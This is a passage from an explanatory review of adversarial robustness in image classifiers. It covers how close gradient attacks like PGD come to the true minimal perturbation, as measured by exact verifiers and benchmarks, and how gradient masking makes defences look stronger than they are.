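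Gradient attacks also succeed more often when they target each wrong class separately. According to *WITCHcraft* (2019), the best reported white-box attack at the time on the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues was a version of PGD that did this. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) compared this kind of attack with an untargeted one on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network correctly classified 52.3 per cent of the pictures under the untargeted attack and 46.9 per cent under the class-by-class attack. Both attacks use only gradients, so the conjecture was too strong for networks like this one, although part of the gain may come from the larger number of runs.

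### Few directions matter

The restart calculation treated all 3,072 dimensions alike, but trained networks respond to some directions far more than to others. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the curvature of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation pictures, for two convolutional networks. For each picture, they took the closest boundary point an attack could find and computed the curvature there in every direction along the boundary. The boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and clearly curved in a few.

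The curved directions were largely the same for different pictures. Fawzi and colleagues extracted 200 shared directions from 100 training pictures and measured how much of each adversarial perturbation lay in the subspace these directions span. The component in this subspace had 0.64 of the perturbation's length for one network and 0.60 for the other. For random noise the figure was 0.25, as expected from √(200/3,072).

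Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, showed that the networks also use these directions to classify ordinary pictures. When they kept only each picture's components along the most curved directions, a relatively small number of directions was in many cases enough to classify it. Moving a picture along flat directions hardly affected any class score. When they confined DeepFool to a chosen subspace, it found small perturbations only if the subspace contained directions that the network used to classify.

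An attack that concentrates on the influential directions has a much smaller space to search. If both directions in the two-score example lay in a known 200-dimensional subspace, and the attacker drew random starts only from the ball within it, about two starts in ten million would land in the better basin, instead of one in 10⁸⁷. A billion restarts would then find that basin. Gradient steps concentrate on the influential directions automatically, because directions that barely affect the scores contribute very little to the gradient.

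Strong curvature can make gradients unreliable, but how much harm it does depends on its direction relative to the gradient. If the loss curves most strongly along the gradient, a step in that direction changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature on 1,000 test points. It averaged 0.43 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Much of the strongest curvature therefore affects how fast the loss rises rather than which way the attack should go, though a cosine of 0.43 still leaves room for the gradient to turn.

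Fawzi and colleagues also tested whether a class can contain isolated regions. In each of three settings, they took 1,000 pairs of pictures to which an ImageNet network gave the same label. Two of the settings included pictures that a perturbation had moved into the class. For every pair, they found a path between the two pictures that stayed in the class at all the points they checked. This suggests that each class forms one large connected region. But a connecting path can run far outside an attacker's budget, so two parts of the same region can still be separate basins near a given picture.

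### How much of the budget must an attacker search?

If misclassified images are plentiful within the budget, it hardly matters which basin a search enters. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2023) measures how plentiful they are with a quantity called adversarial sparsity. Under L2, Olivier and Raj pick a random direction and let PGD search only among perturbations of full length ε that lie within a given angle of it. They use bisection to find the smallest angle at which the attack succeeds, and sparsity is the average of this angle over random directions. A small value means that the attack can succeed close to almost any direction.

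Under L-infinity, the experiment starts from a random corner of the budget, where every value has changed by plus or minus ε. It measures how many randomly chosen values PGD must be free to reset before it finds an error. Each figure comes from 1,000 vulnerable CIFAR-10 pictures, with 100 random directions per picture.

| Network | L2 sparsity (ε = 0.5) | L-infinity sparsity (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
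| ResNet-18, no defence | 0.180 radians (10°) | 57 of 3,072 values |
| Adversarially trained networks | 0.52–0.59 radians (30–34°) | 202–277 of 3,072 values |

On the undefended network, an attacker could therefore set 98 per cent of the values at random and still succeed by choosing the rest. In the two-score example, the successful perturbations of full length 0.7 lie within about 44 degrees of the b direction. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to b, so the L2 sparsity is about 46 degrees, far above the trained network's 10 degrees. The isolated-basin calculation is too pessimistic for networks like the trained one because it assumes a much smaller target.

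A single flat boundary at a distance of 0.09 would also produce a sparsity of 10 degrees when the budget is 0.5, so the low figure need not mean that there are many separate basins. In that case the attacker would succeed from nearly everywhere because the budget is more than five times the minimal distance. As the budget shrinks towards that distance, the set of successful perturbations shrinks to a single point. Easy success within a large budget is therefore weak evidence that a minimum-norm attack finds the smallest perturbation.

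Olivier and Raj compute sparsity only for pictures on which an attack succeeds. This leaves out the pictures where every search failed, which are the most likely to have an isolated basin. The constrained searches also rely on PGD, which may miss errors inside a small angle. The true sparsity can therefore be lower than the measured value but not higher, apart from sampling error.

### Training the loss to be flatter

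Some training methods are designed to make the loss more linear around the data. This makes the gradient more useful to the attacker, but it can also move the nearest misclassified picture farther away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed both effects when they trained their CIFAR-10 network on DeepFool examples for 20 more passes through the data. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255.

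| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, L-infinity version | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The gap between the weakest and strongest attacks fell from 38 points to 4, which indicates that the starting gradient had become much more reliable. At the same time, accuracy under the strongest attack rose by 57 points. More reliable gradients should make an attack stronger, so they cannot explain that rise.

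To explain why less curvature might enlarge the minimal perturbation, the authors approximate the loss by a quadratic. Let c be the increase in loss needed to reach the boundary, g the length of the gradient and ν the greatest curvature. If the loss curves most strongly along the gradient, the minimal distance is

(g/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With c and g both equal to 1, the distance is 0.5 when ν is 4, and it approaches 1 as ν falls to zero. Upward curvature makes the loss rise faster than it would at a constant gradient, so removing the curvature increases the distance the attacker must cover.

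Training on attacked pictures changes more than the curvature, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to reduce curvature alone. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), penalises the difference between the gradient at a picture and the gradient a short step away. It never trains on the loss of an attacked picture. Under 20 PGD steps at a budget of 8/255, a large CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 0.0 per cent after normal training and 41.4 per cent with CURE. This was close to the 45.8 per cent reported for adversarial training, although accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 94.6 to 83.1 per cent with CURE.

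The penalty might have masked the gradients instead of moving the boundary, so the network was also tested with other attacks. With 40 or 100 PGD steps, robust accuracy fell only to 41.1 per cent. SPSA, which estimates slopes from the network's outputs and so does not need its gradients, left 44.5 per cent of the pictures correctly classified and reached similar margins on most of them. These checks make masking less likely, but SPSA was weaker than PGD overall, so its failures are only weak evidence against masking.

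Qin and colleagues penalise departures from linearity directly. Their measure is the largest error of the linear formula anywhere within the budget:

γ = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x)| over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

"Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" defines γ as the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation at an input, over all allowed perturbations. It reports that γ was around 10 on networks trained against one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 on networks trained against four or more. Its training method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), adds γ to the training loss, along with a penalty on the change in loss that the gradient predicts.

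A small γ alone does not rule out a nearby boundary, since a steep linear score has γ = 0 and is easy to attack. But cross-entropy can never be negative, and this limits how steep a nearly linear loss can be. If δ is within the budget, so is −δ. The loss at x − δ must be at least zero, so the gradient can predict a rise of at most ℓ(x) + γ in the direction of δ. It follows that

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ 2ℓ(x) + 2γ

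If ℓ(x) and γ are both 0.1, the loss stays below 0.4 everywhere within the budget, so the correct class keeps a probability of at least 67 per cent. In this case flatness does ensure that no picture within the budget is misclassified.

Qin and colleagues tested each network with attacks of increasing strength to distinguish true robustness from failed searches. The table compares CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at a budget of 8/255.

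| Training | Weak attack | Strong untargeted attack | Separate search for every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.8% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 48.6% | 47.3% | 45.4% |
| LLR | 54.2% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training looked better than LLR under the weak attack but worse under the strongest. The adversarially trained network lost 8 points between the two attacks and the LLR network lost 3, so more of the first network's apparent robustness came from weak searches. The remaining 51.1 per cent is still an upper estimate. The bound above does not guarantee it, because γ was measured with a 50-step gradient search, which may miss the largest error.

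*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) avoids that search by calculating an upper limit on a network's curvature from limits for its layers. The paper uses this upper limit to derive a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change the label. It also proposes penalising the upper limit during training to produce flatter networks that can also have a certified radius.

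## How far from the true minimum do gradient attacks end?

To measure how far an attack ends from the minimal perturbation, researchers need a complete verifier. Given enough time, this program either finds a misclassified image within a given distance or proves that none exists. Researchers have used complete verifiers on small networks to find the true minimum and compare it with the results of gradient attacks.

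### How a verifier proves a minimum

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each rectified unit by linear conditions and one switch, which records whether the unit is on or off. Suppose that a unit's input z can range from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. Its output y then satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uv, y ≤ z − l(1 − v), with v equal to 0 or 1

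If v is 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0. If v is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The verifier adds the limits on every pixel and the condition that a wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. A solver for mixed-integer programs (linear problems with some whole-number variables) then looks for values that meet all the conditions.

In the single-class reading of the two-score example, the rival's score is a − 1 + ReLU(4b − a − 1). Under L-infinity, PGD from the original image changes only a and stops at (1, 0), a distance of 1. For a budget of 0.4, the verifier checks two cases. If the ReLU is off, the score is a − 1, which is at most −0.6. If it is on, the score is 4b − 2, which is at most −0.4. Both are negative, so no perturbation of size 0.4 or less succeeds.

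The attack found a perturbation of size 1, so the verifier searches for the minimum between 0 and 1, starting at the midpoint. A budget of 0.5 is enough, but 0.25 and 0.375 are not. Ten halvings narrow the interval to between 0.499 and 0.5, so the attack's perturbation was twice as large as necessary.

With many units, the solver cannot check every combination of cases, and Tjeng and colleagues gain most of their speed by identifying units that cannot change state within the budget. The unit in the example can never switch on at budgets of 0.2 or less, so it needs no switch variable. One of their MNIST networks has 4,804 rectified units, but on average only 121 of them could change state within an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The solver can also rule out many combinations at once by letting the switches take any value between 0 and 1. This allows every combination of 0s and 1s and more besides,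 so if the wrong class still cannot win, none of those combinations would let it win.

### Ninety attacks on a small network

In a 2017 paper, Carlini and colleagues used the verifier Reluplex to measure how far from the true minimum the Carlini–Wagner attack ends. Their network had three layers of 24 hidden units and about 20,000 weights, and it correctly classified 97 per cent of MNIST digits. They attacked each of ten test digits once for every wrong label. Each of the 90 attacks gave an upper bound on the minimum distance, and they used Reluplex to halve the interval containing that minimum until it was shorter than 0.001. They repeated the experiment under L1 and on a copy of the network trained against PGD.

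The table covers only the runs in which Reluplex finished. The last column is the average of the improvements in each run, so it differs from the ratio of the two average distances.

| Network and norm | Runs finished | Attack's average distance | Proven minimum, average | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
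| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The paper draws no conclusion from the six finished runs under L1. It concludes from the other rows that iterative gradient attacks come close to the optimum, and takes this as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that other gradient methods would do little better than PGD.

Some errors were much larger than the averages. In many runs the proven minimum was 30 or 40 per cent below the attack's result, so the attack's perturbation was about 1.4 to 1.7 times as large as necessary. In the most extreme cases, Carlini and colleagues found that for most of the target labels the gradient had at first led away from the nearest misclassified image, and the search had then settled in a worse local optimum.

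Gradient descent found the proven minimum when it started a small step from the original image towards that minimum, but starting a random step away made little difference. The better basin therefore began close to the original image, but only in certain directions. In 784 dimensions, few random steps would go far enough in one of those directions.

When the attack made a large error on a digit for one target label, it often made large errors for many others too. For a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the proven L-infinity minima were between 21 and 47 per cent smaller than the attack's results. Searching for each wrong class separately would not have removed these errors, because each search already had a single target.

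### What the unfinished runs leave open

Reluplex failed to finish 52 of the 90 L-infinity runs on the ordinary network. The paper's averages imply that the attack's average distance was about 0.078 in these runs, nearly twice the 0.042 in the finished ones. A larger distance allows more units to switch, which gives the verifier more cases to check. The measured error of about 12 per cent therefore comes mostly from digits close to the decision boundary.

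For an unfinished run, Carlini and colleagues used the smallest distance at which the verifier had found a misclassified input before it ran out of time. The average improvement over all 90 runs is then lower, at 6.0 per cent. But that distance is only an upper bound on the minimum, so the attack's true average error could be larger.

L1 runs took longer because Reluplex accepts only linear constraints and ReLUs. Writing each absolute change as |x| = ReLU(2x) − x added 784 ReLUs, one per pixel, to a network with fewer than 100. Exact L1 distances were still hard to compute with later solvers. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) searched for the smallest L1 perturbation that gives an image its second most likely label, but this was feasible only for its smaller MNIST networks.

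The proven distances can also be used to check whether adversarial training helped. In the 35 L-infinity runs where Reluplex finished on both networks, the average proven minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, while the attack's average rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overshot by similar proportions on the two networks, so its ratio was nearly right. Paiton and colleagues' comparison of sparse coding networks also assumed similar overshoots, but nobody had checked this for those networks.

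In 7 of the 35 runs, however, the proven minimum was smaller on the adversarially trained network, by 12.8 per cent on average. A defence can thus increase the average distance while making some images easier to attack.

### How many errors does PGD miss within a budget?

Tjeng and colleagues built a verifier that found minimal distortions 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, fast enough to check an entire test set. They ran it on two network designs, and for every MNIST test digit it either found a misclassified image or proved that none existed. A full test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

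One of these designs was the convolutional network with 4,804 units. It was tested in four copies, each trained to be provably robust at its own L-infinity budget. The table's last column gives PGD's misses as a share of the digits that the network classified correctly before the attack but would misclassify under some perturbation within the budget.

| Budget | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable digits that PGD missed |
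|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a budget of 0.1, PGD overestimates robust accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points. At 0.4 it gives 60.8 per cent, while the true figure is 51.0 per cent.

PGD might need only slightly larger perturbations to avoid these misses. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss digits whose minimal distance was close to the budget. For example, an attack that always overshoots by 5 per cent fails at a budget of 0.4 on every digit whose minimal distance lies between 0.381 and 0.4. If many digits lie in that range, even this small overshoot causes a large error in robust accuracy.

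The largest network in the study was a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 107,496 units. At a budget of 8/255, PGD gave an error of 76.52 per cent, and the verifier bounded the exact error between 77.29 and 77.60 per cent. PGD was therefore within about a percentage point of the exact error, but the network already mislabelled 72.93 per cent of the pictures before any attack.

Networks with the same number of units can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. A second copy of the 4,804-unit design, trained against PGD at a budget of 0.1, had an average of 546 units that could switch, compared with 121 in the copy trained for provable robustness. Verifying the second copy took 136 seconds per digit, compared with 3.5 for the other, and left some digits undecided. The most complete exact results therefore come from networks whose training made them easier to verify, and PGD may do better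 or worse on other networks.

### A pool of attacks against exact distances

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared exact minimum L-infinity distances with the best result of several attacks. They used about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained nine networks by taking three designs and training each one normally, against PGD, and against PGD with extra measures to make verification easier. The networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters.

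For each image, the study kept the smallest perturbation found by any of seven methods, including PGD, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack, a boundary-following attack that starts from a misclassified image, and random noise. The verifier of Tjeng and colleagues then computed the exact minimum. The work took about 45,000 core-hours, including test runs.

| Dataset | Average excess, thorough settings | Average excess, faster settings | Images within 1/255 of the minimum, thorough settings |
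|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.1% | 4.7% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 98.4% |

The excess is smaller than the 12 per cent that Carlini and colleagues found for a single attack. Pooling attacks may have reduced it, since the best result from a pool is at least as good as that of any single member. But the two experiments also used different networks, and this one accepted any wrong label instead of requiring a chosen one. The results do not show how much each difference contributed.

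Extra computation brought little improvement. The faster settings took about eight hours on one desktop computer, and on CIFAR-10 they had a slightly smaller average excess than the thorough settings. This may be because much of the remaining error came from searching in the wrong basin, which more steps there cannot correct. Marro and Lombardi also found that the choice of attacks mattered more than their number for predicting the exact distance, and that removing random noise and the one-step gradient attack from the pool made almost no difference.

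A straight-line fit between the attack distances and the exact distances explained more than 99 per cent of the variation on average for both datasets, so Marro and Lombardi suggest using such a fit to correct the overestimate. If an attack always overshot by 10 per cent, dividing its result by 1.1 would give the true minimum. In practice the overshoot varies, so a corrected distance may fall below the true minimum. The corrected distance is a good estimate for images like those used for the fit, but unlike the attack's original distance, it has no misclassified image to confirm that it is an upper bound.

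The averages leave out the 12 per cent of MNIST examples and 16 per cent of CIFAR-10 examples for which the solver failed to establish the minimum, and these may well include the cases in which attacks do worst. The CIFAR-10 networks were also weak classifiers, with accuracies between 32 and 56 per cent on unaltered images. An average excess of 2 to 5 per cent is well supported for small networks, but it may not hold for ResNet-18, which is roughly 140 times as large as the largest network in the comparison.

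### An upper and a lower bound on larger networks

When exact verification takes too long, researchers can still bound the minimal distance from above and below. An attack gives an upper bound, and an incomplete verifier gives a lower bound by proving that no misclassified image exists within some smaller distance. The verifier usually replaces the network's exact constraints with looser ones that are easier to solve and that allow every output the real network can produce, plus others it can't. If the wrong class can't get the highest score under the looser constraints, it can't in the real network either.

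For a rectified unit, the usual relaxation lets the switch v take any value between 0 and 1. The output may then lie anywhere between the true curve and a straight line above it:

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the two-score example with a budget of 0.4, the unit's input ranges from −3 to 1. At a = b = 0.4 the input is 0.2, so the real unit outputs 0.2 and the rival's score is −0.4. The relaxation allows an output of 0.8, which raises the score to 0.2. The verifier therefore cannot certify this budget, although no perturbation of that size succeeds. For a general budget ε above 0.2, the highest relaxed score is 5ε − 1.8, which reaches zero at ε = 0.36. The true minimum is 0.5, for which the relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.36 and PGD gives an upper bound of 1.

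Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested whether a better relaxation would close the gap. They showed that a large family of verifiers relaxes the network one layer at a time and then computed the tightest result any of them can give. The experiments took more than 22 processor-years.

Even the tightest relaxation improved only slightly on one that takes much less computation. On ten MNIST digits, the L-infinity distance found by PGD was typically 1.5 to 5 times the certified distance for networks trained normally or against PGD. The ratio fell below 1.5 only for networks trained with a relaxed bound. On ten CIFAR-10 pictures, it was between 1.5 and 2 for all the networks.

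The error builds up because every unit that might switch adds some slack. These verifiers also give each unit in a layer its own range, even though two units may never reach their extremes together. This makes the ranges too wide, which widens the ranges in the next layer further. More units and layers therefore tend to loosen the lower bound, even if the attack has found nearly the true minimum.

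Using exact results for small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified distance under L-infinity was less than half the true minimum. Attacks on networks of similar size overshot the minimum by only a few per cent on average, so most of the gap between the attack and certified distances on small networks probably came from the verifier. This could also be true of larger networks, but the bounds alone cannot confirm it.

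The exact error can also be closer to the verifier's bound than to PGD's. In one network tested by Salman and colleagues, trained with a relaxed bound at a budget of 0.3, the exact error was 59.85 per cent. The tightest relaxation gave an upper bound of 60.17 per cent, and PGD gave a lower bound of 57.29 per cent. For a network of similar size trained against PGD at a budget of 0.1, an exact solver given an hour per digit could only narrow the error to between 16.25 and 34.37 per cent. The relaxation's bound was 61.59 per cent and PGD's was 15.86 per cent, so PGD may have missed anywhere from almost none to more than half of the errors.

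### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Newer verifiers first try the relaxed problem and, if that is not enough, split it into smaller problems in which some units are fixed as on or off. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) used one such verifier, α,β-CROWN, on seven-layer convolutional networks. These networks learned partly from adversarially trained "teacher" networks of the same design and partly from a penalty based on a crude but easily computed bound.

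For these networks, the gap between proof and attack was small. The upper figures come from AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Accuracy proved by the verifier | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.98% | 94.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08% | 68.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.19% | 31.14% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the attacks can therefore have missed errors on at most 0.85 per cent of the pictures. No such conclusion is possible for the teacher network, which kept an accuracy of 41.99 per cent under AutoAttack, because the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. Ten pictures are a small sample, but Melis and colleagues got the same result for the teachers at all five combinations of dataset and budget they tested.

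Making a network easy to verify lowers its accuracy. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the teacher trained for 8/255 was right 73.55 per cent of the time and the verifiable network only 53.69 per cent. The gap between accuracy under attack and proven accuracy also depends on the training method. With the same teacher and verifier at 2/255, a rival method gave 69.97 per cent under attack and 59.80 per cent under proof, while the paper's own method gave 68.38 and 65.20 per cent. The rival's network did better under attack but worse under proof, so it is unknown which network has the higher true robust accuracy.

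### Scoring attacks against the best attack

For most networks in practical use, researchers have no useful lower bound and can only compare attacks with one another. The 2025 version of AttackBench by Cinà and colleagues compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Each implementation may use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The benchmark's reference for each image is the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found.

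An attack's score on one network depends on the area under its curve of robust accuracy against budget. That area is the average perturbation size, with a size of zero for images the network already mislabels. For the images it labels correctly, the score is therefore equivalent to

(ε₀ − attack's average distance) / (ε₀ − reference's average distance)

Here ε₀ is the reference's largest distance for any image, and larger distances count as ε₀. A score of 100 per cent means the attack matched the reference on every image. The benchmark calls the average of these scores over several networks "global optimality".

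The name is misleading if it suggests a comparison with the global optimum, because the reference consists of attack results and can itself be far from the true minimum. If all the attacks stopped at (1, 0) in the single-class version of the two-score example, each would score 100 per cent with a perturbation twice as large as necessary.

The score also differs from the percentage error in distance. Suppose ε₀ is 1 and the reference needs a perturbation of 0.2 on average. An attack that needs 0.3 has perturbations 50 per cent larger, yet it scores 0.7/0.8, or 87.5 per cent. If one unusually robust image raises ε₀ to 2 and barely changes the averages, the same attack scores about 94 per cent.

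The leading scores on CIFAR-10, averaged over five networks, were:

| Norm | Best attack | Score | Second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | FMN | 85.3% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | Auto-PGD for L1 | 90.9% |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9% | Auto-PGD | 92.9% |
| L-infinity | Auto-PGD, targeted | 97.6% | Auto-PGD | 97.5% |

FMN is the minimum-norm attack of Pintor and colleagues. σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN are also gradient attacks that look for small perturbations. Auto-PGD works with a fixed budget, so the benchmark added a search for the smallest budget at which it succeeds. With this search, Auto-PGD performed about as well as attacks designed for the minimum-norm problem, as the equivalence of the fixed-budget and minimum-norm problems would suggest.

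No attack reached 100 per cent, so even the best attacks sometimes missed a smaller perturbation that another attack found. The best scores were higher on ImageNet, at about 98 per cent or more. But the ImageNet tests included only 35 implementations, leaving out some that had done badly on CIFAR-10, and a smaller pool can only weaken the reference or leave it unchanged.

Differences between implementations of the same attack were sometimes larger than differences between attacks. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9 per cent, while the version in the ART software library scored about 26 per cent. Cinà and colleagues traced this to the number of random starts, which was one in the original and five in ART. The extra starts at each perturbation budget used up the 2,000 passes before the search could try smaller budgets. With unlimited computation, extra starts would never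 make the best result worse.

On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD was weaker than the version in the AdvLib library. It scored 36.2 per cent under L2 and 39.1 per cent under L-infinity, compared with 95.9 and 97.0 per cent for AdvLib's version. The paper notes that the original used cross-entropy, while AdvLib used a loss based on a ratio of score differences, which does not change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. It also reports five programming errors in attack code, some of which stopped an attack from running at all.

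## When does a network look robust only because the search failed?

On the small networks that complete verifiers can handle, gradient attacks usually end within a few per cent of the minimal perturbation. Other networks have far less helpful gradients, because of how someone built or trained them, and the same attacks can then miss almost every misclassified image. The damage to the gradient need not extend far from the picture. Let t be the change along one direction, as a share of the budget, and suppose that a wrong class has the score

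t − 0.5 + 3 max(0, 0.1 − |t + 0.05|)

relative to the correct class. The last term is a bump that covers only a tenth of the range from −1 to 1. Without the bump, a full step along the gradient ends at t = 1, where the score is 0.5 and the attack succeeds. With it, the slope at the picture is −2 instead of 1, so a full step ends at t = −1, where the score is −1.5. PGD in small steps climbs the bump and stops at its top, where the score is −0.25. An evaluation with either attack would count this picture as robust, although the decision boundary is still only half the budget away.

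Gradient masking can make a network look robust even though misclassified images lie near the original, because the gradients are of little use to an attack. The gradients may be missing, noisy or misleading, and each fault needs a different remedy.

### Gradients that a design destroys

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust against white-box attacks, without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are gradient masking caused by the defence's design. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

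One of these defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes none of these digits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues computed the scores with the real encoding and the gradient as if each jump from 0 to 1 were a ramp. This gradient is slightly wrong at every step, but following it for many steps still produces misclassified images. Using the ramp for the scores as well made the attack many times less effective.

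Another defence resizes each picture at random and pads it with zeros before classifying it. The size and position can combine in 12,528 ways, and a gradient computed for one combination may be a poor guide to the next. The designers attacked a small fixed set of combinations and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at each step and followed the average gradient, so they did not need to cover every one.

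A third defence, PixelDefend, uses a generative model to replace each picture with a more probable one nearby before classification. The replacement involves many successive passes through a network, and the chain rule multiplies their slopes, so the gradient can become too small to guide an attack. Twenty slopes of 0.1, for example, multiply to 10⁻²⁰. Here too, a simple approximation of the backward pass restored a usable direction.

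| Defence | Fault in the gradient | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Missing | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Noisy | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

All three rows use an L-infinity budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80 per cent under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30 per cent, while adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50 per cent. The encoding therefore made the network weaker, probably because the network trained against an attack that the encoding had made ineffective.

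### A random step that improves the gradient

Training can produce a misleading gradient without anyone designing it. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied networks trained on one-step attacks, which are much faster to compute than PGD. This training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. But the attack follows the network's own gradient, so the weights also determine which pictures the attack produces. The loss can fall because no harmful picture lies within the budget or because the gradient now leads the attack to harmless ones, and both solutions satisfy the training objective equally well.

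The main test case was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had earlier trained on one-step attacks that moved each picture towards the network's least likely class, with L-infinity budgets of up to 16/256. Tramèr and colleagues found that one step reached 19 per cent of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7 per cent on the one trained on attacks. The cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient was larger on the trained network, 0.17 compared with 0.10, so the one-step attack did worse because the gradient pointed in a poor direction, not because it was too small.

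The remedy was a new attack that first uses half the budget to move every pixel up or down at random. It then computes the gradient there and uses the other half for a gradient-sign step. The table gives the share of pictures misclassified at a budget of 16/256.

| Network | No attack | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
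| Inception v3, one-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

In so many dimensions, the random step by itself should change the scores very little. It mainly moves the point where the attack computes the gradient. In the bump example, a random step to t = 0.5 followed by a gradient step of 0.5 reaches t = 1 and succeeds, while after a random step to −0.5, the gradient step leads back to the picture and the attack fails.

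The attacks in the last two columns of the table differ only in their first step, which is random in one and follows the gradient in the other. On the one-step-trained Inception v3, the random first step did better, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the gradients there were worse than random directions for finding misclassified images. This was not true of the trained Inception ResNet v2, where the gradient first step did better. The random step also helped on both ordinary networks, so some roughness close to the data seems normal, and one-step training makes it much worse.

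An adversarially trained network can look more robust than it is when its own gradient gives the attack a poor direction. Tramèr and colleagues plotted such a network's loss along the sign of its gradient and along a perpendicular direction taken from another Inception network. The loss curved sharply near the image, and the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss farther away. Perturbations computed on Inception v4, which was trained without the defence, raised the network's error to 36.3 per cent, compared with 26.6 per cent for perturbations from its own gradient.

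Tramèr and colleagues then added perturbations computed on other, fixed networks to the training data, so that the perturbations no longer depended on the weights being trained. On two Inception v3 networks trained this way, the one-step attack again reached 13 and 18 per cent of the iterative attack's loss. The worst error under transferred attacks fell from 40.8 per cent to about 34 per cent. But white-box attacks with a random step or several gradient steps were still about as effective as before, so the nearest misclassified images remained within the perturbation budget even after the gradient was repaired.

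### Overfitting to the one-step attack

The misleading gradient can appear partway through training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports this in a CIFAR-10 network trained on gradient-sign examples. Early on, the one-step attack raised the loss about as much as PGD did. Later it raised it far less than PGD did, and plots showed that the loss had become sharply curved near the data. Researchers call the sudden form of this change catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under the one-step attack stays high while accuracy under PGD collapses, so someone who monitors only the attack used in training won't notice the failure. This is consistent with measurements by Qin and colleagues, who found that the loss is far less linear on networks trained with one or two attack steps than on those trained with four or more.

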